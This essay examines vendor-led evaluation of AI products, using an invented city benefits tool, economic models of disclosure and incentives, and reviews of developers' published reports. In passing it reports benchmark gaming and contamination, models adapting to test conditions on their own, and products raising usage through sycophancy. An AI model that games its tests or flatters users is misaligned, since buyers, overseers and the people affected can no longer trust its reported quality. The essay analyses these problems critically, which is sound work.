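# Vendor-led evaluation of AI products and the case for independent evaluation after deployment

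## What vendor-led evaluation is and who else can evaluate

In vendor-led evaluation, the company that makes or sells an AI product controls the testing. It sets the questions, picks the methods or decides what to publish. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said that under the standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Buyers, users and regulators learn most of what they know about AI products from these evaluations. Outside tests, audits and studies of products in use let others make some of those decisions.

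In an invented example, a city's benefits office buys an AI tool that drafts replies to people who write in about housing support. The tool takes in the claimant's letter and case file, looks up the rules and produces a draft, which a caseworker edits and sends. The only figure in the vendor's brochure is that 95 per cent of the drafts were correct on a set of test letters.

The vendor wants to know whether the new version beats the last one, which errors to fix first and whether the city will renew. The city is the deployer, the organisation that puts the product to use, and it cares about its backlog, its costs and the number of decisions that people appeal. It may bring in an independent adviser, an expert with no stake in the product, who will ask whether the test letters resembled the city's own post and whether the contract lets the city see the tool's logs. An auditor works through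 a list of criteria, such as whether a caseworker checks every draft, and whether every refusal explains the right of appeal and the office can prove it. The claimant wants to know whether the letter is right about this month's rent.

Claimants are the easiest of these people to leave out. Raji, Xu and colleagues observe in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that companies' internal reviews consider, at most, the concerns of regulators and customers. Their example is policing software, whose makers naturally put the police first, although the people being policed may want something different.

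### First, second and third parties

Evaluators are usually classified by their relationship to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, offers a version of this classification that works well for products. It calls an audit first-party when the developer's own organisation conducts it, second-party when a contractor of the developer does, and third-party when the auditor has no contract with the developer. The same categories fit evaluations of every kind, provided that a third party must also be free of the developer's control.

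Other writers define these terms differently. Raji and colleagues define a second party as the other side of a contract, or someone whom that side hires. Their example of a third-party audit is the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, but Facebook hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to do it, which would make it second-party work if the category depends on who hires the auditor. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts an audit by a customer as second-party, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves the word "external" for hired auditors and counts regulators, journalists and non-profits as third parties. A buyer therefore can't tell much from the phrase "third-party testing" in a brochure without knowing who hired the tester.

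Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that how an evaluation is arranged matters more than its label. Its independence depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who sets the question, who grants access and who controls publication.

An evaluation can fail on any one of the five while passing the rest. On choice, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims for AI systems rest either on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. A vendor choosing among four laboratories can pick the one with the easiest test, even if all four are honest. On pay, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks that evaluators accept no reward that depends on their findings, and that AI companies neither own them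 nor give them other significant business.

The choice of question is easier to overlook. A laboratory could carefully grade the benefits tool's drafts for grammar and tone and publish everything, but never check whether the tool had worked out the entitlement correctly. Access is a separate problem, because the developer usually holds what the evaluator needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that outside evaluations of the most advanced models typically happen when the company opts in or when it commissions and pays for them, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. Control over publication can also affect what the public learns. Raji and colleagues cite the consulting firm ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a seller of hiring software, where they say the company's control over publication distorted what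 outsiders learned from the consultants it had hired.

This list omits some pressures. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for leaving out pending job offers, donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies and an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Each of these could influence an evaluation, but other evidence is needed to show how often that happens.

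Real arrangements often mix the categories. The table sets out three that the benefits office might meet.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the question | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor hires an outside laboratory | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, or both together | Vendor | Depends on the contract |
| A university team studies the vendor's logs | The team | A public grant | The team | Vendor | Depends on the data agreement |
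| The city pays for a pilot that the vendor's staff run | Vendor | City | Vendor | City and vendor | City and vendor |

The hired laboratory is a second party even if its work is good. Whether its evaluation is also vendor-led depends on the contract. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives an example of terms that protect an evaluator's independence. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, refuses money that would give a funder editorial control and promises to disclose when a developer has paid for an evaluation. It had done no paid evaluations when the policy was last updated. It also reports that 38 per cent of its 2025 revenue came as donations from the personal holdings of OpenAI and Anthropic employees, so an evaluator can take no fees from developers and still get much of its income from their staff.

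The university team is a third party as long as the vendor cannot select the records or block the paper. If the data agreement gives the vendor either power, the study is vendor-led, even if a professor is an author. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the data, computing power, funding and model access it requires. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, evaluators who had authority over the design but not these resources reached partial independence at most. Part of that result follows from the definitions, because the paper counts the risk of losing access as a loss of independence. The practical problem remains, though, because a team that gets only one extract of logs can publish a good paper and then be unable to repeat the study after the next product update.

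The pilot is the most misleading of the three. It takes place in the city's offices, uses the city's letters, and the city pays for it. But the vendor's staff choose which cases to include and how to count a success, so it is a first-party evaluation. If the city had designed and run the pilot itself, the city would have been a third party by the hiring test, though one with its own reason to hope that the purchase had been wise.

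### Capability, market and outcome metrics

Who evaluates is half of the matter. The other half is what they measure.

A capability metric, such as the brochure's 95 per cent, measures what a system can do on set tasks. A market metric measures commercial success, for instance the share of caseworkers who open the tool every week. An outcome metric measures what changes for users and for the people affected, such as the share of claimants who receive the right payment on time.

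The three can diverge. Suppose the office sends 4,000 letters a month and the tool gets 95 per cent of drafts right, as promised. That leaves 200 wrong drafts. If caseworkers catch three in four, 50 wrong letters still go out. Suppose also that, before the tool arrived, caseworkers made mistakes in 1 per cent of letters, or 40 a month. The office now sends ten more wrong letters a month, even though the capability score is accurate and staff may like the tool because it saves them typing. To tell whether the tool reduces errors, the office also needs the caseworkers' catch rate and their old error rate, and the vendor's test set contains neither.

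*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, suit questions such as how often a system gives the most accurate answer. Finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work calls for programme evaluation, the kind of study researchers use to judge a social policy by its effects.

A good score for the underlying model is even weaker evidence of a good outcome. A product adds other parts to the model, such as a search over the city's rule book and filters on the output. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that makes up a refund policy. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a made-up deadline for appeals. A general-knowledge benchmark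 has no questions about the company's refund policy or the city's appeal deadlines.

Wang, co-founder of the start-up Kaon AI, defends market metrics in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*. Wang argues that tests of single answers cannot reveal why a user gave up on a product days or weeks later, and that the evidence is in the product's own record of who came back. This is a fair objection to benchmarks, and Schwartz and colleagues would accept much of it. But retention measures only the satisfaction of users, and in the benefits office the user is the caseworker, not the person who loses money when a letter is wrong.

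### Before and after release

Pre-deployment testing takes place before a product goes into use. Monitoring continuously collects data from the running system, such as error reports, the share of drafts that caseworkers rewrite and the number of appeals, but does not by itself produce a verdict. A post-deployment evaluation, which some writers call post-operational, is a planned study of the product in real use that ends in a judgement, perhaps that the office should keep using the tool for simple enquiries but not for refusals.

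*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses medicine as a model for how the stages of evaluation fit together. Drugs go through staged trials first, but some side effects emerge only in use. For example, reports to a US adverse-event database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. A warning and new dosage advice followed for males aged 12 to 17, the group most at risk. Results from monitoring should also inform later laboratory tests. If monitoring shows that AI-written code works but that people often misunderstand and misapply it, the next round of tests should cover readability as well.

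A test result becomes outdated because the product and the way it is used keep changing. In March the vendor of the benefits tool replaces the underlying model. In June the city extends the tool to disability benefits, whose claimants write longer and more complicated letters. In September a manager who is short of staff lets routine drafts go out unread. The brochure still gives a figure of 95 per cent, which was measured on the old model, with shorter and simpler letters, in an office where somebody checked the drafts. The vendor caused only one of those changes, so even a vendor that retested the tool after every update would miss the other two.

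Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. It can also be hard to establish exactly what an old test examined. For example, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products.

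### Advisers and auditors

An adviser counsels a buyer, deployer or developer but does not certify anything. This work starts before the purchase. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), where AAA stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous, lists areas in which buyers need expert help, including vendor due diligence, contract adequacy, terms of use and robust monitoring. For the benefits office, the most valuable advice might be to add a single contract clause giving the city its own copy of every draft and edit.

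An auditor checks a product or an organisation against stated criteria and documents a finding. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a US government report on AI accountability, puts two questions near the top of any audit, whether the system suits the setting where people will use it and whether it performs as its maker claims. One person is poorly placed to be both adviser and auditor, because an adviser who designed the city's checks would later be auditing their own design. Two newer roles extend the auditor's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessors as outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a public authority designates to judge whether AI systems meet set criteria.

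### What vendors do best

The vendor's own testing is still needed. Vendors have incentives to flatter their products, but they also know things that nobody else does. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, conclude that only developers can report with authority on where training data came from, who moderated the content and on what terms, what the system cost and what infrastructure it runs on. NTIA says that companies assessing their own systems have better access to the relevant material and, as of 2024, had more mature methods than independent evaluators. It also expects that independent evaluators will often start from a company's self-assessment.

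Vendors can also test early, when faults are easy to fix, and can fix the ones they find. Suppose the benefits tool keeps misdating appeal notices. An auditor can count the errors and perhaps guess at a cause, but the vendor's engineers can trace the fault to an outdated page in the rule book, replace the page, rerun the old test letters to make sure nothing else broke, and send the fix to every other city that uses the tool.

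NTIA also reports industry commenters' warning that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish their internal tests. The commenters have an interest in this conclusion, but the effect is plausible, and it is a reason to let vendors do some testing without publishing the results.

Longpre and colleagues argue, however, that developers and deployers cannot find every critical flaw, especially in uses the developers never considered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, also says that third-party assessments may help to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supply missing expertise. The vendor has better access to the product and is better placed to fix it, but these advantages give it no special claim to choose the evaluator, set the question or control publication. The engineers who fix the appeal notices need the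 logs and the code, but they can do the job just as well if somebody else publishes the number of claimants who missed a deadline.

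## Theory: why a seller's own tests tend to favour the product

Even if a vendor publishes only true figures, buyers can still end up with too high an opinion of its product. The vendor chooses what to test, what counts as a success and which results to publish, and it improves the product against tests it already knows. Each of these practices tends to favour the product, even when everyone involved is honest. Economists also have a serious counterargument, that suspicious buyers force sellers to disclose their bad results along with the good ones.

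### Choosing the question

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks. The employer can measure the results of only some tasks, and can tie pay only to those results. If it pays more for a measured task, the worker takes attention away from the unmeasured ones, because an hour spent on them now means giving up more pay. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and to drill the basic skills in the exam.

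Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without some care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the homeowner should then pay a fixed fee. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, whereas a builder on a fixed fee will still do some work and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

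The same reasoning applies to an AI vendor, although it answers to a market instead of an employer. A city comparing brochures for a benefits tool can see its accuracy score (a capability metric), and the vendor's investors can see its weekly use (a market metric). Improving either may bring in money. The vendor earns nothing for reducing the number of claimants who miss an appeal deadline, because nobody counts them. So its engineers work on accuracy and convenience, and its testers measure the same things. A study of what happens to claimants would take months, need the city's records and add nothing to this quarter's sales, so it can go undone for years even if nobody means to hide anything.

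This does harm only when the tasks compete. In the model, rewarding one task can help another if work on the first makes the second easier. For example, a better search of the city's rule book raises the vendor's test score and gets more claimants the right payment. The harm arises when the easiest way to gain another point on the test does nothing for claimants.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that rewards for the first cannot draw effort away from the second. They were writing about employees, but the same reasoning suggests that people whose income does not depend on the accuracy score should study outcomes.

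### Choosing the definition, the comparison and the test data

Once the vendor has chosen accuracy as its measure, it still has to decide which letters to test on. Suppose the benefits tool gets 98 per cent of simple letters right and 88 per cent of complicated ones. A test set with seven simple letters for every three complicated ones produces the brochure's 95 per cent. If six in ten of the city's letters are complicated, the same tool gets only 92 per cent of them all right. The vendor may just have used the letters it could get, and simple letters are easier to collect and mark.

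The score also depends on how the vendor defines a correct draft. A vendor that accepts any draft a caseworker could send after a light edit will report a higher score than one that requires every date and sum to be right. The choice of comparison also affects how good the result looks. An error rate of 5 per cent is half that of a rival tool that gets 10 per cent wrong, but five times that of caseworkers who get 1 per cent wrong. The sales team will probably use the comparison with the rival tool.

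Better-informed buyers do not entirely solve this problem. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both start from a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, so a perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions in every 100 cases. If the prosecutor can design the investigation but must report its findings honestly, the best design for the prosecutor implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this but still convicts all 60, because an implicated defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough to convict.

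A vendor can do much the same by choosing a test that every good product passes and many poor ones also pass. A buyer who understands the test will correctly judge the odds that the product is good, but will still buy more often than they would with a stricter test.

Vendors sometimes write the test themselves. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety evaluation for AI in mental health, notes that there can be an innocent reason to release a benchmark with a new model, since older tests may be too easy for the model or may not cover everything it can do. But it also warns that a joint release can be advertising, especially when the new model scores highest, probably because its developers had the test during training.

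Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, list other decisions that go into an evaluation, such as which risks to study, how to draw out a model's abilities and how to score the results. They see a conflict of interest when AI companies make these decisions about their own models. Hiring an outside evaluator does not fully solve the problem, since a vendor can look for a lenient one and an honest auditor may favour a client without noticing.

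### Reporting the best result

Suppose a vendor builds ten variants of a product, with different prompts or settings, and tests each of them once. All ten have a true score of 70, but each measured score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, which is 70 + 1.54 × 2, or about 73.1. If the vendor publishes only that score, it will overstate the product's performance by about three points on average, even though the score came from a real test.

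| Variants tested | Expected best score when every true score is 70 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 73.1 |
| 20 | 73.7 |
| 100 | 75.0 |

The size of the error affects the overstatement more than the number of variants does. At a true score of 70, a pass-or-fail test of about 525 questions gives scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. Using four times as many questions halves the standard deviation and therefore the overstatement.

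The calculation assumes that the variants are equally good, that their errors are normally distributed and independent, and that the vendor publishes only the winner. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because developers usually run all their variants on the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every variant scores higher, which doesn't help any one of them beat the others. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the expected overstatement falls by half, to about 1.5 points.

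The overstatement is smaller when the variants differ more in true quality. If the errors are still independent but the true scores vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected top score rises to about 74.4. The winning variant's expected true score is then about 72.2, so the overstatement is 2.2 points. With a standard deviation of 4, the expected top score is 76.9 and the expected true score is 75.5, so the overstatement falls to 1.4 points. Trying many variants is good engineering and does find better products, but it is a mistake to advertise the winner with the score used to select it. A single new test of that variant, on fresh questions, would give an unbiased figure as long as the vendor published the result whatever it showed.

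*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem where developers search automatically for the best prompt. It distinguishes the score of the prompt that looked best during the search from the score the whole search procedure would earn on new tasks. In experiments with eleven open-weight models, separating the two scores could change whether tuning appeared to beat the default settings.

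The effect can arise even when each of many vendors submits only one model to a leaderboard, because the top-ranked model is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTA or Luck?* that the effect is strongest when the leading models are nearly equal, and estimate that top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. Developers add further selection when they privately test several variants and publish the best, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines.

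A seller can also skew its results deliberately. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Anyone reading results compiled this way would see a set of high scores that no single model had achieved.

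### Optimising against a known test

In the example of the ten variants, the test overstated the quality of a product that stayed the same. A vendor can also change the product in ways that raise its score more than its usefulness. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in connection with monetary policy. Once people know which measure they are judged by, they work on improving the measure instead of serving its purpose. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies this principle, known as Goodhart's law, to AI testing.

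Suppose the benefits tool fails 25 of 500 test letters, a score of 95 per cent. The engineers read the 25 failures and start fixing them. Some fixes are general, such as replacing an old table of rents. Others help only with these letters, such as a rule that responds to one claimant's odd phrasing. A month later the tool passes 490 of the 500 letters, or 98 per cent, but it gets only 96 per cent of new letters right. The 500 letters were a fair sample of the tool's work until the engineers used them to decide what to fix.

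With language models, the same thing can happen during training. *The Benchmark Trap* describes contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, and a subtler practice, where developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test. Both raise the score without a matching gain in general ability. Gasser and colleagues add that models can adapt to test conditions without a human directing them to.

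Gasser and colleagues consider the decay of AI metrics inevitable, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for benchmarks or reported them strategically. It compares estimates of models' abilities from benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published results with estimates from benchmarks on which they had not. However, it counts a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading laboratory had reported a score on it even once. This loose definition probably mixes benchmarks that developers worked hard on with others they barely noticed, which would make a real effect harder to find.

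*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how Goodhart's law can operate without any provider planning to cheat. Six simulated providers invest in skills such as reasoning, coding and safety, and observe the effect on their benchmark scores. The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do. The providers learn that investing for the benchmarks raises their scores faster than investing for consumers does, and a gap opens between scores and consumer satisfaction.

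The obvious remedy is to keep test sets private so that vendors cannot optimise for them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach; it comes from Forum AI, a company that builds independent evaluations. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, private tests narrowed the gap on ten of thirteen benchmarks but widened it on three. The private version of a clinical test, for example, gave more credit for general reasoning, in which the providers were already strong, and less for medical knowledge, so scores rose although no product had improved. Dave and colleagues chose the weights that produce this result and offer it as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards, but it suggests that a private test can measure the wrong thing. Private tests also do not remove the luck that Xu and colleagues describe, which comes from having a limited number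 of questions.

### When customers' choices mislead

Market metrics such as renewals seem to avoid these problems because they come from customers. A renewal is good evidence of quality when the person who pays for the product also uses it, lives with the results, and can soon tell whether it worked. A programmer who pays for a coding assistant and sees bad code fail within minutes nearly meets these conditions.

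In a benefits office, a manager buys the tool, a caseworker uses it, and a claimant loses money when the tool is wrong. Suppose the vendor tests two versions. One flags every doubtful amount and asks the caseworker to check it, while the other fills in the most likely figure. Caseworkers finish sooner with the second and use it more. The manager sees a shorter backlog and renews the contract. If the vendor picks the version that gets used more, it will ship the one that is worse for claimants and record the change as an improvement.

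Complaints can correct this only if people notice the errors. In the example from the previous section, 50 wrong letters went out each month. If one recipient in ten appeals, the office hears about five of them, and the other 45 look like successes. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Dave and colleagues treat AI systems as credence goods, with benchmark scores as a proxy for qualities that consumers cannot assess directly.

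*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI designers may then increase usage more through sycophancy and signs of trustworthiness than by making answers easy to check. Gasser and colleagues give the example of a platform governed by a measure of user engagement, which ends up promoting polarising content because it keeps people scrolling. In both cases, usage would be a poor guide to quality even if the company measured it accurately.

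### The argument that silence gives sellers away

The argument so far assumes that buyers take published results more or less at face value. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyse what happens when they do not. Milgrom considers the two arguments essentially the same, and economists call the result unravelling.

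Suppose five vendors have tested their tools and scored 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75. If none of them published, buyers would expect a score of 85 from each, so the vendor with 95 would do better by publishing. Buyers would then expect 82.5 from the other four, so the vendor with 90 would publish too. That would lower the average of the rest to 80, so the vendor with 85 would publish. The vendor with 80 would follow, because buyers would otherwise expect 77.5 from it. Buyers could then infer that the only vendor that hadn't published scored 75.

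Milgrom proves the general result for a salesman who may conceal facts but may not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, so the salesman can do no better than to disclose everything. The result depends on several premises. If they held in the market for AI products, sellers would gain nothing from selective reporting, and buyers would have much less need of independent evaluators.

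**Buyers can verify the claims.** Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a law against false advertising might be enough. Buyers can check some AI claims this way, since anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark. Claims about outcomes are much harder to check. To confirm that the benefits tool had reduced appeals in another city, the office would need that city's records and a sound comparison. Even a verified claim, like the brochure's 95 per cent, may not answer the buyer's question. Unravelling leads the seller to disclose facts it already has, but does not make it collect the facts the buyer needs.

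**Buyers know what evidence exists.** Milgrom's model also assumes that buyers can verify a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows, but hardly any buyer of AI products can do this. A vendor that publishes four benchmark results may have run four tests or forty. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that unravelling breaks down when the buyer is unsure what the seller knows. If each of the five vendors in the example has only an even chance of having run the test, a silent vendor may be hiding a poor score or may have no score to hide. Buyers then expect about 83 from any silent vendor, so vendors that scored 75 or 80 keep quiet.

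Making vendors publish every result would stop them from hiding bad ones, but it would also weaken their incentive to test. Polinsky and Shavell model this trade-off in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, compulsory disclosure serves consumers better for any given amount of information, but firms learn more about their products' risks under voluntary disclosure because they can keep quiet about bad results. The model formalises the warning that industry commenters gave NTIA. A rule that required vendors to run the tests as well as publish the results would address much of this concern.

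Buyers may not infer bad news from what a seller leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. As expected, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. A city that buys a benefits tool every five years gets very little such feedback.

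Even a suspicious buyer has limited time. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported, but not how much worse they are. Readers of a one-page brochure drawn from forty internal tests are in roughly the same position.

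Sellers may all reveal their quality even if disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure can survive exactly when the cost never exceeds what a seller gains by revealing its quality instead of being assumed to have the lowest. The cost of rerunning a benchmark may well meet that condition, but the cost of a year-long study of claimants may not, particularly for a small vendor whose result would be decent but unremarkable.

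Disclosure can also weaken a company's lead over its rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory with verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. A public warning helps others protect themselves, but a rival may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. An outsider who took silence as a sign of a weak system would then be wrong. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but in many cases it also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival's research. The model has only two laboratories and one type of hazard, and it concerns warnings about danger, not ordinary product quality. Still, it identifies a risk of disclosure that is absent from Milgrom's model of a salesman.

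### Reputation and repeat purchase

A seller that can hide its test results may still fear losing its customers. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the classic account of this. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises it as saying that sellers expect future prices above their costs and keep quality high to continue earning that profit.

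Suppose the city's contract earns the vendor a profit of $100,000 a year, which is worth $1 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The vendor could save $300,000 once by neglecting the rule book. If the city is certain to notice and leave, the vendor would lose more than it saves. If the chance of that is only one in five, the expected loss is $200,000, so neglect is profitable.

Rasmusen's model adds the spread of information among buyers and the cost of switching to another seller, both of which matter a great deal for AI products. One city's bad experience can lose the vendor twenty contracts if cities share what they learn, but it may lose the vendor none if the contract forbids the city to publish its findings. An office that has rebuilt its work around the tool may tolerate a year of poor performance because switching would be worse. Updates further weaken the pressure to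 maintain quality, since the reputation earned by last year's model carries over to whichever model the vendor uses now.

Concern for their reputation gives vendors strong reasons to test for faults that buyers notice quickly and often, such as slow responses, code that will not run or a chatbot that invents a refund policy. Buyers can therefore place more trust in the results of these tests. Vendors have much less reason to look for an error that underpays a claimant if neither the claimant nor the caseworker ever notices it, because it poses much less risk to their reputation.

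## Reviews of what developers publish

If vendors mostly test for what sells and what could embarrass them, their published documents should have predictable gaps. Researchers can look for these gaps by collecting release reports, regulatory summaries and journal papers and recording what each leaves out. Such a review can show that a document omits a subject, but not whether its figures are right or whether the company ran a missing test and didn't publish the results.

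### Social impact reports on foundation models

Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers issued with their foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They added 248 sources that appeared after release. Of these, 211 came from third parties, 17 from developers testing their own models, and 20 from developers testing both their own and their rivals' models. The search ended in October 2025, so the review does not cover newer models.

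Sixteen annotators scored the reports from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions of social impact. A report that did not mention a dimension got 0, and a vague remark such as "We check for X" got 1. A concrete result with little detail about the method, such as a bare benchmark score, got 2. A report got 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put its result in context. When two annotators independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85 per cent of them.

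First-party reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The table shows where developers reported nothing at release and where third parties ran evaluations. A study that tests several models is counted once for each model.

| Dimension | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
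| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

The two averages exaggerate the gap between developers and third parties. A developer who says nothing about privacy gets a zero, but a third-party source enters the data only because someone chose to evaluate, so third parties almost never score zero. Two-thirds of the developers' scores at release were zeros. Without those zeros, the paper's tables imply a developer average of about 1.7, roughly one point below the third-party average instead of nearly two. Reuel and colleagues also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from their search for third-party studies, while the first-party documents included blog posts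 and press releases. Peer reviewers usually require a description of the method, and the scale gives higher scores to sources that include one.

The 0.77 figure seems to include reports that developers issued after release, which works in their favour because those reports were usually fuller. At release, companies averaged 0.56.

The gap remains large in a regression that controls for the year, the provider, its country and the type of organisation. The odds of a higher score were about nine times lower for first-party reports than for third-party evaluations on financial costs, and about a hundred times lower on unequal performance. Reuel and colleagues write that the gap persists across all seven dimensions, but they found no third-party evaluations of working conditions, so their data can show it for only six. The regression also includes developers' scores of zero, so it does not correct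 for who chose to evaluate.

Developers covered sensitive content most consistently. One interviewee, who works at a university, said that companies worry about toxic output as part of managing corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance have less to do with their reputation. This fits the theory that vendors test for faults the public notices quickly.

### Why reporting declined

Reporting on environmental costs has fallen sharply, from an average score of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker for bias, where the average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter. These figures come from small and changing groups of developers, so comparisons within one company are more informative.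 Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely with its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues see similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people to find out why reporting had changed. They describe the interviewees as representatives of model developers, although three worked at universities or in civil society. One interviewee, who works on model design at an American company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company plays down bias in the current political climate. Another said companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad.

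These remarks are candid, and they match the incentives that economic theory describes. But the interviewers found their subjects through personal contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking for an explanation. The interviews therefore suggest possible motives for the decline but are not independent evidence that it occurred.

Some gaps have a more innocent explanation. Reuel and colleagues attribute the thin reporting on privacy and working conditions partly to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation is weaker for environmental impact, which several developers used to report in detail. But one interviewee said that some computing providers will not disclose where their data centres are. A developer then knows how much energy it used but not how clean the local electricity was.

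Late reporting is another problem. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report and published its fairness results a year and a half later. By then, many buyers would already have chosen a model.

Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a report gave, not whether the test was sound. A bias test that recognised only two genders could get a 3 if it was fully documented, and a careful study would get a 1 if the report summarised it in one vague sentence. They also studied models, not products, so the city could not tell from even a perfect score for privacy reporting whether its benefits tool could put one claimant's details into another's letter.

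### Research on AI in use

Companies also publish research papers, which could fill some of the gaps in their release reports. To see whether they do, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help classify the papers, and identified 1,178 as work on safety and reliability.

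They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. Only 4 per cent of company papers matched, compared with 6 per cent of university papers. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted six company papers on behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion. They found none from either group on addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

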